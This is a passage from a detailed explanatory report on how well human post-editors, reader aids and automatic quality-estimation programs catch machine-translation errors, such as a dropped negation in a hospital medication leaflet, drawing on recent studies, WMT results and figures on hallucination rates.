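Highlights should also suit an audience better than they suit a publisher, because the audience can read the marked words. The nearest test from 2026 is the speech translation game by Han and colleagues. Among participants with only basic French, accuracy was 68.8 percent with highlights, 63.8 percent with no aid, and 60.9 percent with a French transcript. These groups had only four or five people each, so the differences may be due to chance. The highlighting software also had a correct English version of the speech to work from, which an ordinary app would lack. Han and colleagues consider supporting people who know nothing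 of the source language an open problem.

Software could also do the comparing. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) describes a system that translated English versions of Pali scriptures back into Pali and measured how much of the original wording returned. An English reader could use the resulting warnings without knowing Pali. In a sample of 3,000 passages, deliberately weighted toward risky ones, the worst-scoring fifth contained 67.1 percent of the major errors. However, about three-quarters of the passages in that fifth had no major error, and a cheaper score based mainly on how unusual the Pali was did slightly better, at 71.0 percent.

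A warning is useful only if the reader can act on it. A patient who sees "Deje de tomar" ("Stop taking") flagged in red needs the phone number of someone who can tell them what the original English was.

### Asking the other person

People talking through machine translation can ask each other to clarify a confusing message, but they often don't. Robertson and Díaz, in *Understanding and Being Understood* (2022), had 19 pairs act out conversations about housing and work through Google Translate. One person in each pair wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Igbo or Tagalog. Afterwards, the researchers went through the messages with each participant. By their rough count, people ignored the confusing part of a message 60 times, guessed its meaning 21 times and asked for clarification 20 times.

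In one role-played conversation, a parent told a prospective nanny that a child had a cashew allergy, and asked about experience with allergies and training with an adrenaline injector. The nanny understood from the Igbo translation that the child was stubborn, and answered, "I can handle them." The parent took this as reassurance about the allergy. The person playing the nanny told the researchers that he had understood everything, and discovered the mistake only when he saw the original.

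People also blamed each other for the software's errors. The software translated a tenant's polite question about when someone could fix the ceiling as "Please hurry up and get someone to fix the ceiling", and the landlord assumed the tone was the tenant's.

Robertson and Díaz suggest letting either person mark a message as unclear, with the mark visible to both, and supplying clarification phrases that professionals have translated in advance. These aids would help people who know they are confused, but neither the parent nor the nanny was confused.

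Doctors already check patients' understanding with a method called teach-back, in which patients explain in their own words what they are going to do. A nurse could ask, through an interpreter or an app, "What will you do with the tablets if you start to feel better?" A patient who had read the mistranslated leaflet would say they planned to stop taking them, and the nurse would know that something was wrong. The app might also mistranslate the question or the answer, but this would hide the first mistake only if it reversed the meaning again.

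## What professional post-editors catch and miss

Suppose the aids in the previous section lead hospital staff to have a freelance translator post-edit the leaflet. She may still overlook the missing "no", even with the English and the Spanish side by side on her screen. In two experiments with planted critical errors, professionals working without aids corrected only 44 percent of the errors in one and 62.5 percent in the other.

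### The job and its standard

Someone who translates a leaflet from English into Spanish from scratch has to work out what the English means before writing the Spanish, so she is unlikely to write the opposite of what she has just understood. A post-editor starts with a finished Spanish sentence, decides whether it matches the English, and changes only what needs changing.

Customers usually order either light or full post-editing. In light post-editing, the editor makes the text understandable and leaves clumsy wording alone. In full post-editing, she brings it up to the standard of a human translation. Either level should restore the lost "no". *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 2026) reports that industry guidelines often tell editors not to polish a sentence if the machine got its meaning right. Leaving such sentences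 alone saves time and avoids new errors, but the editor still has to check that the meaning is right.

The international standard for post-editing machine translation is ISO 18587, which covers full post-editing by people and the competence they need. ISO (2017) still lists the first edition, from April 2017, as current, and marks it for revision. *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) summarises the requirements. A post-editor needs the same six competences as a translator: translation, language, research, culture, technology and the subject of the text. Post-editors should also have a general knowledge of machine translation and its common errors. Yamada doubts that this last requirement is as easy as it sounds, because different systems make different errors and the technology changes quickly.

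DIN (2026), the German standards institute, put a draft of the second edition of ISO 18587 out for public comment from 11 September to 11 November 2026. Its title refers to "non-human translation output" instead of machine translation. Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, an article for a British association of translation companies, explains that the drafting group wanted this term to include generative AI. Crossley had expected publication in October 2026, so the new edition is running late. It gives more weight to customer needs and risk assessment, and adds guidance on whether a text is suitable for post-editing. DIN's contents list has revision as a separate step after post-editing, and annexes on light post-editing, post-editing by software and quality estimation.

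Translation companies, freelancers and in-house language departments can be certified under ISO 18587. A certificate is evidence that the hospital's supplier uses qualified people and follows a set process. To find out how many errors such people correct, researchers have to give them a text whose errors are already known.

### Thirteen planted errors

In QE4PE, Sarti and colleagues studied post-editing with 42 professional translators, half working from English into Italian and half into Dutch. For each language, three translators first edited the texts in their usual software. Twelve others then took part in the main experiment, and six more marked the remaining errors.

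The main experiment used 51 documents, with about 6,800 English words of medical abstracts and social media posts. NLLB, an openly available translation model, had translated them. Sarti and colleagues planted 13 critical errors among the model's own mistakes, the same ones in both languages, and divided the 12 editors for each language into four groups of three:

- One group saw the plain translation.
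- One saw highlights on wording that at least two of the three earlier editors had changed.
- One saw highlights from quality estimation software trained on errors that people had marked.
- One saw highlights where the translation model had been unsure of its own wording.

The table shows what share of the six editors in each condition, three per language, corrected some of the planted errors.

| Planted error | No highlights | Highlights from human edits | Highlights from trained software | Highlights from model uncertainty |
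|---|---|---|---|---|
| A title, "The Last of Us", translated literally | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Verb with the opposite meaning | 67% | 83% | 83% | 67% |
| Lost negation | 50% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Two numbers swapped | 17% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| All 13 errors | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |

Highlights raised the share of planted errors that editors corrected by 16 to 19 percentage points. Much of that gain came from acronyms. Four of the 13 errors were wrong acronyms, three of which no one corrected without highlights. Of the other nine errors, editors corrected about 61 percent without highlights and 70 to 74 percent with them.

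The lost negation is the closest match to the hospital's leaflet. A medical abstract said that "no significant differences were found" between patients' principal diagnoses, and the version with the planted error said that significant differences were found. Only 10 of the 24 editors put the negation back. Both automatic methods had highlighted the passage in both languages, yet only 5 of the 12 editors who saw those highlights corrected it, compared with 3 of the 6 who saw none. These numbers are too small to show that highlights were useless for this error, but the highlights did not solve the problem. When the error is a missing word, the highlighted words beside it are correct in themselves, so editors may take the highlight for a false alarm.

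The highlights based on human edits covered only about 65 percent of the planted errors. For most of the others, it seems, no more than one of the three earlier editors had changed the wrong words, even though all three were working in software they knew. (A missing word may also have left nothing to highlight.)

### What the editors thought, and how much they changed

Most of the editors said the highlights had not influenced their choices or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction", since they often marked wording that was correct. Only one editor came to favor the highlights, even when they were based on human edits. The highlights may have been a nuisance and still made a difference without the editors realizing it, since someone who corrects a highlighted error cannot know whether she would have noticed it anyway. A translation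 company that decides whether to buy such software by asking its editors could therefore reject something that works.

The highlights did not consistently save time either. Two-thirds of the editors who had them worked more slowly on the medical texts than they later did without highlights, and some took twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds worked faster with the highlights.

Without highlights, the Italian editors changed 5 percent of the text and the Dutch editors 14 percent. With highlights, the Italians changed 12 to 16 percent and the Dutch 9 to 11 percent. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may play a part. But each group had only three editors, and editors in the same group differed a great deal. Of the three Dutch editors without highlights, one changed 2 percent of the medical text, one 10 percent and one 19 percent. All three were professionals working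 on the same documents, and any of their results could truthfully be called post-edited.

NLLB is also older than the language models that most people now use. Sarti and colleagues chose documents in which software had found several likely errors, so the editors had plenty to correct. A leaflet translated by a current model would probably contain far fewer errors. The experiment is better evidence about how editors handle errors than about how many errors a reader will meet in 2026.

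### Accuracy errors survive more often

The planted errors were artificial, but post-editors showed a similar weakness with the model's own errors. After the main experiment, the remaining translators marked errors in the unedited and edited versions of 148 passages. Across both languages, the machine translations had 58 major accuracy errors and 36 other major errors, such as bad grammar or unreadable phrasing. After editing without highlights, an average of 32 major accuracy errors and 11 other major errors remained. Editing therefore reduced the number of major accuracy errors by 45 percent and the number of other major errors by 69 percent.

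These are net figures, since editors may have removed one error and added another. Annotators also disagree about what counts as an error, as the first section explained. But Comparin and Mendes found a similar pattern in an earlier study of English-to-Italian translation, which Yamada cites. Post-editors correctly revised 85 percent of the errors, but a relatively high number of accuracy errors remained. Post-editors are hired because they can compare the translation with its source, yet they seem to share some of the audience's difficulty in noticing errors when a sentence reads well.

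### Editing the output of language models

van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter edits?*, ran a similar test with translations from a language model. Eight Dutch professionals, typically with more than ten years' experience, each edited eight English news or medical texts of about 200 words. Every text had two planted critical errors, which included altered negations, serious mistranslations and serious omissions. The editors worked on two texts without help and two with highlights from quality estimation software. For another two, highlights showed where a language model would change the translation, and for the last two they could also see and accept its suggested wording.

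Without help, they corrected 62.5 percent of the planted errors. They corrected about 91 percent with either kind of highlight and 84 percent with suggestions. Each figure is based on 32 opportunities to correct an error, so the difference between 91 and 84 percent may be due to chance.

The figures for highlights are too optimistic for everyday use. The quality estimation software had found only 11 of the 16 planted errors, and van Tellingen and colleagues highlighted the other five by hand, because they wanted to know whether highlights help when they are in the right place. Suppose that editors correct 91 percent of highlighted errors and 62.5 percent of the rest. With the software's own highlights, they would correct about

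(11/16 × 0.91) + (5/16 × 0.625) ≈ 0.82.

Even this assumes that highlights elsewhere do not make editors less careful with unmarked text.

As in QE4PE, most of the editors (five of eight) thought the highlights made no difference to the errors they found. Seven said the suggestions helped, although they corrected slightly fewer planted errors with suggestions than with highlights alone. None of the aids significantly changed the editors' speed or the overall quality of their work.

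The conditions were good by commercial standards. Editors had no time limit, worked at their usual desks and were paid at the upper end of normal Dutch rates. They still missed more than a third of the planted errors when they worked without aids.

### Errors that editors add

An editor can also make a correct sentence wrong. Mihalache and Varela Salinas asked 20 Spanish translation students to post-edit ChatGPT-4.5's version of a 127-word German news report on inflation, and recorded problems or changes for 12 of them. ChatGPT had made 67 errors in these 12 students' drafts, counting an error once for each draft it appeared in. The students corrected 37 of them, left 23 alone and replaced 7 with different errors. They also introduced 28 errors into wording that had been correct.

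The edited texts therefore contained 23 + 7 + 28 = 58 errors, only nine fewer than the drafts. A further 37 changes replaced one acceptable wording with another, which took time without improving the text. The students were better at correcting visible faults than errors of meaning. They corrected all but a few of the typographical errors, but corrected only three tense errors and left nine.

This result comes from a single short text, and the students' German was only around intermediate level, so professionals would presumably do better. The other eight students had no recorded errors, but nobody asked them how they had worked. Even so, the result matters for a hospital that asks a bilingual nurse to "look over" a translation, because a reviser with a weak grasp of the source language may miss that a "no" was dropped and may also introduce an error into a correct sentence.

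Knowledge of the subject helps too. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two groups who post-edited French translations of English research abstracts about language technology. One group was 16 researchers in that field, whom the organisers encouraged to edit abstracts of their own papers. The other was four people from the translation world, including linguists and students. In the 24 abstracts both groups edited, the researchers corrected 255 errors, left 68, replaced 30 with other errors and introduced 33 new ones. The translators corrected 194, left 131, replaced 33 and introduced 26.

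After editing, 131 errors remained in the researchers' texts and 190 in the translators'. The researchers knew the right technical terms and, where they were editing their own abstracts, exactly what the English was meant to say. The hospital's equivalent would be a doctor who wrote the leaflet and reads Spanish well. But all the critical errors the translators left were in one text edited by one person, so this group of four is weak evidence about translators in general. Distortions of meaning were among the most frequent remaining errors in both groups.

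### Does fluent output make editing harder?

Yamada's study suggests that editors, like readers, find the remaining errors harder to spot when the translation is smoother. In 2014, Yamada had 43 Japanese students post-edit Google's translation of a Wikipedia text about Steve Jobs. At the time, Google used a statistical system, which built sentences from phrases in earlier translations. In 2017, Yamada repeated the exercise with 28 students and Google's new neural system.

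Students corrected an average of 78 percent of the 31 major errors in the old translation, but only 68 percent of the 10 in the new neural translation. The edited neural translations still had fewer major errors left, an average of 3.2 compared with 6.9. Students reported about the same effort for both systems, although they changed less of the neural translation. Individual students corrected between 40 and 90 percent of its major errors.

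Yamada's explanation is that neural systems make errors like a human translator's, which students find hard to recognise. But the students might have been just as alert in both years. If the new system stopped making the errors that are easiest to spot, the remaining errors would be harder to spot on average, and the correction rate would fall.

The table gives correction rates from all five studies. The rates are not directly comparable because the studies used different texts and defined errors differently. The rates for Minder and colleagues and for Mihalache and Varela Salinas were calculated from their counts, and an error counts as uncorrected if the editor replaced it with another error.

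| Study | Editors | Errors counted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarti and colleagues | 6 professionals, without highlights | Planted critical errors | 44% |
| van Tellingen and colleagues | 8 professionals, without highlights | Planted critical errors | 62.5% |
| Yamada | 28 students, neural translation | Major errors | 68% |
| Minder and colleagues | 4 people from the translation world | All errors | 54% |
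| Minder and colleagues | 16 researchers in the subject | All errors | 72% |
| Mihalache and Varela Salinas | 12 students | All errors | 55% |

### Why trained people miss errors

One likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a given starting point. An editor who has just read a plausible instruction in Spanish, such as "Stop taking the tablets", may read the English source as confirming it. A translator who starts from the English has no draft to influence her reading. None of these studies measured anchoring directly, but it would explain why accuracy errors survive more often than clumsy wording, which an editor can notice without checking the source.

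Errors in good translations are also rare. Suppose that one leaflet in 50 contains a critical error and an editor spends half an hour on each leaflet. She will work for 25 hours, on average, between critical errors. In the experiment by van Tellingen and colleagues, editors came across one about every 100 words. These studies did not test how days without finding a serious error affect an editor's attention, but they are unlikely to improve it.

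Haste may not explain why post-editors miss errors. Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between how fast editors worked and how much they improved the text, and the students who edited the German news report had 45 minutes for 127 words. But these editors mostly worked at their own pace, and someone who is fast because they are skilled differs from a careful editor rushing to meet a deadline.

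Pay may add to the pressure. An editor who earns 4 cents a word (an invented rate) makes 40 dollars an hour at 1,000 words an hour and 80 dollars at 2,000. The quickest way to double her speed is to read the translation and look at the source only when something seems odd. She would then catch roughly what a careful reader of the translation alone would catch, and her customer, who cannot read Spanish, would see no difference. One translator in QE4PE said that post-editing was often poorly paid and left translators less in touch with the text, and another said that using it to save costs lowers quality.

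### The people doing the work

Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed translators in Quebec in November and December 2025 for *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*. They invited all of the roughly 2,750 members of the province's professional association. 175 completed the questionnaire, and many more answered part of it. Most translate from English into French, a pair that AI systems handle relatively well, so they may feel pressure from AI earlier than other translators.

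More respondents agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting from translation to post-editing. Many reported losing work and having clients who insisted on AI tools. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4 percent were thinking of it and 17.8 percent were undecided. Respondents were less hostile to the technology itself, and the most common answer, from 44 percent, was mixed feelings.

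People with strong views may have been more likely to respond, and some who are thinking of leaving may stay. But those who do leave may be difficult to replace. Nearly half of the respondents who answered the background questions had more than 20 years' experience, and only about 2 percent had less than three. Of the 48 respondents in a position to supervise students on work placements, 23 were less willing to do so because of AI or no longer willing. Any plan that relies on expert review needs people who can still translate without a draft, and new translators need somewhere to learn that skill.

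### Post-editing still improves the text

Post-editing did improve all these texts, in most cases by a large amount. In QE4PE, professional annotators scored passages from 0 to 100 before and after editing, and in most groups the gain was close to the maximum possible. In the study by Minder and colleagues, the average score rose from 62 to 78 after the translators edited the texts, and to 87 after the researchers edited them. Automatic scoring can miss these gains. In both studies, software that scored the same texts measured much smaller improvements than people did, and none for QE4PE's medical texts.

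None of the four experiments from 2025 and 2026 included a version of the same text translated from scratch, so they don't show that the hospital would get a safer leaflet by paying for a fresh translation. A translator who never saw the faulty draft could not have copied its mistake, but human translators also omit words and misread numbers.

A high average score or a low MQM penalty can hide a dangerous error. Suppose a hospital group machine-translates 1,000 leaflets, and 20 of them contain one critical error each. If its editors correct 62.5 percent of these errors, seven or eight dangerous leaflets go out instead of 20. The editing is well worth paying for, but the hospital group should not tell its doctors that the leaflets are free of critical errors.

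A second editor would catch some of the errors the first one missed. In QE4PE, editors without highlights missed 56 percent of the planted errors. Based on the success rate for each error, two of these editors picked at random would both miss about 40 percent. That is more than the 31 percent (0.56 × 0.56) expected if their misses were independent, because some errors were hard for everyone. For example, nobody in that group corrected three of the acronyms.

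### What "reviewed by a human" can mean

The phrase could describe a subject expert who compared every sentence with its source, or a freelancer who read only the Spanish translation and corrected some punctuation. It could also describe the Dutch editor who changed 2 percent of a text or the colleague who changed 19 percent. At best, it means that a competent person had the chance to correct each error and probably corrected more than half, so any particular sentence may still be wrong.

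The hospital can make the phrase mean more by asking its supplier whether the reviewer read both languages well and knew the subject, whether they compared every sentence with the English or only checked that the Spanish read well, and whether a second person revised the result. It can also mark the lines that would be dangerous if wrong, such as doses and instructions to stop or continue a medicine, and ask the reviewer to confirm each one separately. The reviewer then has to check what those lines say, for example that the Spanish tells patients to keep taking the tablets, and not only that they read well.

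The hospital could also copy the researchers' method. With the supplier's agreement, it could have a bilingual colleague plant a few known errors in some of the texts it sends for review, count how many come back corrected, and remove the rest before publication. This would give the hospital its own estimate of how much its human review catches, though not of how many real errors remain in a given leaflet.

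## What automatic quality checks catch and miss

Software can check a leaflet in seconds, and in one recent test the best program found more of the serious errors than a professional linguist did. But such programs sometimes give a dangerous sentence a perfect score, and they are much better at ranking translation systems than at finding a single wrong sentence.

### How the programs work

The oldest programs compare a translation with a reference, which is usually a human translation of the same text. Suppose the hospital had a correct Spanish version of the tablet sentence, "No deje de tomar los comprimidos si se siente mejor". The faulty version lacks only the "No", so all nine of its words appear in the reference, which has ten. A simple word-overlap score is

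F1 = 2 × (9/9 × 9/10) / (9/9 + 9/10) ≈ 0.95.

"No deje las pastillas aunque se encuentre mejor" is also correct, but it shares only four words with the reference and scores 0.44. The program chrF, which compares short runs of characters instead of whole words, doesn't solve this problem.

Newer programs learn from human judgements. According to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, COMET-22 turns the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates a score from the three lists. Its developers trained it on scores that people had given to translations, mostly in WMT's contests from 2017 to 2019. CometKiwi does the same without a reference, so a hospital could use it on a new leaflet. xCOMET also marks which words are wrong and how serious each error is. MetricX-25 is a language model that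 Google retrained to produce scores. All these programs can recognise a correct translation in unfamiliar wording, but they may miss a dropped "no" if their training data contained few such errors.

A general language model can mark translation errors without special training. The user gives it the source, the translation and instructions, often with a few worked examples, and asks for a list of errors in MQM form, showing the wrong words, type and severity of each. The results depend on the examples. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, asked GPT-5.2 to mark errors in translations from English into Russian. It found 53 percent of the severe errors without worked examples and 63 percent with two examples that several experts had marked together. Examples from WMT's ordinary human markings made its error marking slightly worse overall.

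The probabilities that the translating model assigns to words are another signal. If the model gave "No" a probability of 60 percent and "Deje" 35 percent at the start of the tablet sentence, and the software picked "Deje", the low figure would be a useful warning. But the model might also give "comprimidos" 50 percent and "pastillas" 45 percent because Spanish has two good words for tablets. A low probability can mean either that the meaning is uncertain or that several words would do, and the model can also give a wrong word a high probability.

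### The tablet sentence in a check

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, describe a checker that sends three separate requests to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini. For the hospital's leaflet, it should work like this:

1. The first request contains only the Spanish sentence and asks for faults in grammar, spelling and style. There are none.
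2. The second contains the English and the Spanish and asks for differences in meaning. The model should report an omission and quote the word "not" from the English, since there is nothing in the Spanish to mark. On a scale from 1 to 4, this error deserves a 4.
3. The third contains the whole Spanish leaflet and asks whether names and terms stay the same throughout. They do.

The program then adds up the severities and puts a minus sign in front, so the sentence scores −4. It counts any error of severity 3 or 4 as major. Only a sentence that scores 0 counts as free of errors.

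Only the second request includes the English, so if the model overlooks the missing "not" there, the other two requests cannot catch it and the sentence passes as perfect. The total can also mislead, as it can in MQM, because four slight changes of wording, at severity 1 each, would give −4 too.

### Ranking translation systems

WMT compares such programs every year. Lavie and colleagues presented its findings in October 2026 under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page. Hospitals could run a small open model on their own computers without sending patients' documents to another company. *How Small Can You Go?* tests whether even smaller models, with fewer than two billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), can find errors that change the meaning in English-to-German translations.

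*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) reprints some of the official 2026 results, which cover eight language pairs. The table shows how well six programs agreed with human annotators, with 1 as perfect agreement. The first column of figures measures agreement on which translation systems are better overall. The second is a correlation that measures agreement on how much better one translation of a passage is than another.

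| Program | Needs a reference | Ranking systems | Comparing translations of one passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The language models did best on both measures without using a reference translation. In 2025 they led only in ranking systems, while three older programs that use references led on single passages. The organisers have since changed how they measure agreement on single passages, so the two years' figures are not comparable. The references may partly explain chrF's good result. WMT (2026) announced that it would produce them by post-editing machine translations or selecting from them, so they may resemble the competing systems' wording more than a fresh human translation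 would.

Even at the best correlation on single passages, 0.736, the program's scores account for only about half of the variation in the human scores (0.736² ≈ 0.54).

Averaging explains why a program can rank systems well and still be unreliable on a single sentence. Suppose its score for each sentence is typically 15 points out of 100 too high or too low, at random. Over 1,000 sentences, most of these mistakes cancel out, and the average is typically off by only

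15 / √1,000 ≈ 0.5 points.

The average score is accurate enough to separate two systems whose true averages are two points apart. But the score for the tablet sentence is still off by 15 points, and the hospital needs to know about that sentence. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that always go in the same direction, such as those from never noticing a lost negation.

People's scores vary just as much. When the Hunyuan team asked ten annotators to score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English, the standard deviation of their scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points. Ten runs of the team's own checker, TransRubric, varied by only 3.3 points. But consistent scores can still be wrong, as they would be if a checker overlooked the missing "no" every time. When TransRubric picked the better of two translations, it agreed with the experts about 60 percent of the time. The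 annotators averaged 55 percent, although three of the ten did better than TransRubric.

### Finding the errors

To test how well programs find individual errors, Popov and colleagues had three professional linguists independently mark 600 English-to-Russian translations. They compared each program's marks with those of two of the linguists, and did the same with the third linguist's marks to see how far one expert agrees with others. They call their own design ORBIT.

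| Who marked the errors | Severe errors found | "Severe" marks that were right | Cost per 10,000 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professional linguist | 65% | 65% | $48,920 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 34% | 37% | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 with an older prompt, GEMBA-MQM | 45% | 51% | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 with ORBIT | 75% | 64% | $85 |
| ORBIT with three models, combined by a fourth request | 82% | 71% | $1,720 |

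The best version sends the translation to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then has Anthropic's model merge their lists of errors. It found more of the severe errors than the third linguist did, and was right more often when it marked an error as severe. At 17 cents a passage, a hospital could afford to run it on every leaflet. GPT-5.4 found 45 percent of the severe errors with one prompt and 75 percent with another, so a hospital learns little about the quality of a supplier's checks from the model's name alone.

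Popov and colleagues chose their design after trying many variants on these same translations, so these results probably overstate how well it works. But it also did well on data from other languages. In English-to-German translations, it found 62 percent of the severe errors, while a second human annotator found 49 percent. In Chinese-to-English translations, it found 68 percent, compared with 63 percent for a second annotator.

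The same program seems to raise many false alarms in other data. For English to Italian and English to Chinese, only about 10 percent of its marks matched an error that WMT's annotators had marked. A second annotator's marks matched only 20 and 18 percent of the time. Some of these apparent false alarms are probably real errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), skilled translators marked translations that WMT's annotators had already covered. The earlier annotators had caught only 21 percent of the errors the translators found, and two automatic programs had caught between 33 and 44 percent. WMT's results therefore partly measure agreement with people who miss many errors, and a program that found every error would score poorly on precision.

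Automatic checks can also mark the right words but label a severe error as minor. Popov and colleagues counted such errors as found, and they report that language models and human experts both often rate major errors too low. A hospital that looked only at the errors its software labelled "major" would miss some that the software had found.

### Sentences that pass as error-free

Publishers mostly want a yes or no for each sentence, so in 2026 WMT added a task in which programs pick out passages that contain no errors and could be published without human review. Simple accuracy is a bad measure here. If 20 of a hospital's 1,000 translated sentences are wrong, a program that passes all 1,000 is 98 percent accurate but catches none of the errors.

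WMT (2026) therefore scores the programs with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect result and about 0 for a program that does no better than chance. Suppose another program flags 15 of the 20 wrong sentences and 60 of the 980 correct ones. It is right about 935 sentences, so its accuracy is lower, at 93.5 percent. Its MCC is

(15 × 920 − 60 × 5) / √(75 × 925 × 20 × 980) ≈ 0.37.

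The numbers under the square root are the counts of sentences the program flagged, sentences it passed, sentences that were wrong and sentences that were correct. The second program is far more useful than the first, but it still passes five wrong sentences.

Most programs produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which a sentence passes. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, chose a version of their checker whose results changed little if the cut-off was slightly too high or too low. They preferred it to a version that did better at its best cut-off, because nobody could know in advance how strict WMT's new annotators would be. A hospital has the same problem whenever it changes its translation system or starts on a new kind of text. Their program prompts GPT-5.4 only for a score, without a list of errors or reasons, which keeps it cheap to run but doesn't show a reviser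 where to look.

### Fluent errors, small words and weak languages

Each year WMT, a machine translation conference, invites researchers to write test sentences that expose faults in automatic scoring programs. The 2025 tests showed that these programs could give good scores to fluent text unrelated to the source. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* also reports that gender bias was systematic and that scores agreed poorly with human judgement in languages with little training text.

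A program can rate translations surprisingly well without using the source. In 2024, a control program that saw only the translation agreed with human ratings about as well as CometKiwi, which also uses the source. Their average scores were 0.650 and 0.640. This is possible because a system that mistranslates usually also produces clumsy wording, so clumsy wording is a sign of mistranslation. The method fails when a translation reads well but is wrong, and an audience that cannot read the source misses these errors too.

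Small changes, such as a different number or a missing "not", are also a danger. The software in the studies by Mehandru and colleagues and by van Tellingen and colleagues missed some serious errors, though it was weaker than the best software of 2026. None of the 2026 results above gives a separate rate for lost negations, changed numbers or wrong names, which is what a hospital would most want to know.

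Some of these errors are easy to check for in other ways. A few lines of code can compare the numbers in a leaflet with those in its translation, and a person can review any that differ. Negation is harder to check, because languages express it in many ways and a good translation may turn "do not stop" into "continue".

### Translators tuned to their own judge

A checker is less trustworthy when developers have used it to improve the system it is checking. For example, a translation system can produce 100 versions of a sentence and keep the one the checker scores highest. That version is usually better than the first, but it may have been chosen because it contains an error the checker can't detect, and the same checker will then give the system an excellent score.

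The Hunyuan team built TransRubric to measure progress and guide development of its translation models, then used it as the main measure of the new model. The table compares the old and new models on TransRubric and GEMBA, which uses a different language model as the judge. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Test | TransRubric, old to new | GEMBA, old to new |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult Chinese–English texts | 81.4 to 88.9 | 88.8 to 89.8 |
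| Chinese and 32 other languages | 90.4 to 94.1 | 90.4 to 90.7 |
| Chinese and 64 languages with less training text | 63.9 to 91.5 | 66.4 to 86.6 |

GEMBA and TransRubric, the team's own measure, both show a very large improvement in the 64 languages with less training text, so that gain is probably real. On the other two tests, nearly all of the improvement appears only under TransRubric. GEMBA may be giving good translations similar scores near the top of its scale, or the new model may have learned what TransRubric rewards. Human ratings would help settle this, but the team reports them for the new model's translations only on computer games.

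One of TransRubric's two judges is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which also took part as a translator. With reasoning turned on, it had the highest average score under TransRubric but only the fourth highest under GEMBA. The GEMBA scores are too close together to prove that the model favours its own work, but a publisher should avoid using the same model to translate and to check, because a model that misreads an English sentence when translating is likely to misread it the same way when checking.

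### Novels

In a study of fiction, readers' opinions differed clearly from the results of automatic checks. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, chose 15 recent novels in French, Polish and Japanese that had published English translations, and had two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, translate the opening of each, about 8,000 words. Fifteen keen readers compared the versions without knowing which was which. Each reader took two books, and each book had two readers.

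Every automatic measure that Ferstler and colleagues tried, including language models acting as judges, favoured the machine translation over the human one. Readers who read both versions in full preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, though with so few comparisons this could be chance (p = 0.148). The same readers later compared the texts side by side in passages of about 300 words and chose the human version in 522 of 772 cases, a significant difference.

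The readers judged only the English, so the study does not show which version was more accurate. They praised the human translations as natural and immersive, qualities that error-checking programs don't measure. They also tended to prefer whichever version they believed to be human, although they correctly identified the machine's in only 17 of 30 cases. The machine translations also had an advantage in the automatic scoring. During production, automatic reviewers had checked every passage and sent weak ones back for revision, so the final text had already passed a check similar to the ones that later scored it.

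A checker may also penalise human translators for translating freely. Kim and colleagues' program ranked about 30 translation systems in each language pair, along with some human translations. Two pairs, Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese, included both post-edited human translations and ones written from scratch. In both pairs, the post-edited text ranked first and the translations written from scratch ranked 15th. Kim and colleagues suggest that the post-edited text may simply have been more polished, or that the program penalises freer wording but not wording close to the source. They could not tell which without human ratings.

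*REBEAL* (2026), however, argues that human references are no longer the best translations and that automatic measures fail to detect this. A program that treats a human reference as the right answer will mark down a machine translation that improves on it.

### Invented content

Language models sometimes add things that are not in the source, which researchers call hallucination. In an example from *Hy-MT3*, the older Hunyuan model translated an advertisement for a creatine supplement into Chinese and added that creatine has "outstanding efficacy". The English calls creatine and magnesium a "powerful pairing" but makes no such claim about creatine. A Chinese reader would take the added phrase for normal advertising. *Hy-MT3* also reports that the older model sometimes kept writing past the end of the source.

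Published estimates of how often AI translations invent content differ widely. *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients* (Voss, 2026) reports that Alibaba researchers tested 17 language models on 11 language pairs and found rates between 33 and nearly 60 percent. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) measured a rate of 0.127 percent, or about one translation in 800, in a model that had not yet been trained to hallucinate less.

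The two studies may define hallucination differently, but the choice of sentences probably matters more. If researchers collect sentences that have already caused models to invent things, they should expect a high rate. Such a collection lets them compare models on hard cases, but it doesn't show how often a model invents something when translating a normal leaflet. Readers can't take the Alibaba figure as the share of AI translations that contain invented content unless they know its sentences were ordinary.

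The training in the 2025 study cut the rate from 0.127 to 0.005 percent, or one in 20,000. It also lowered the model's average COMET score by 1.0 point. Someone who chose between the two versions by average score would have picked the one that invented things 25 times as often. Mixing in ordinary translation training then recovered 0.8 points and kept the lower rate.

Software should find a whole invented sentence more easily than a "not" dropped in translation, because nothing in the source corresponds to the invented sentence. A short addition such as "outstanding efficacy" is harder to find. A checker that relies mostly on the wording of the translation may miss even a whole invented sentence, since it can be as fluent as the rest.

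### When no bilingual person is available

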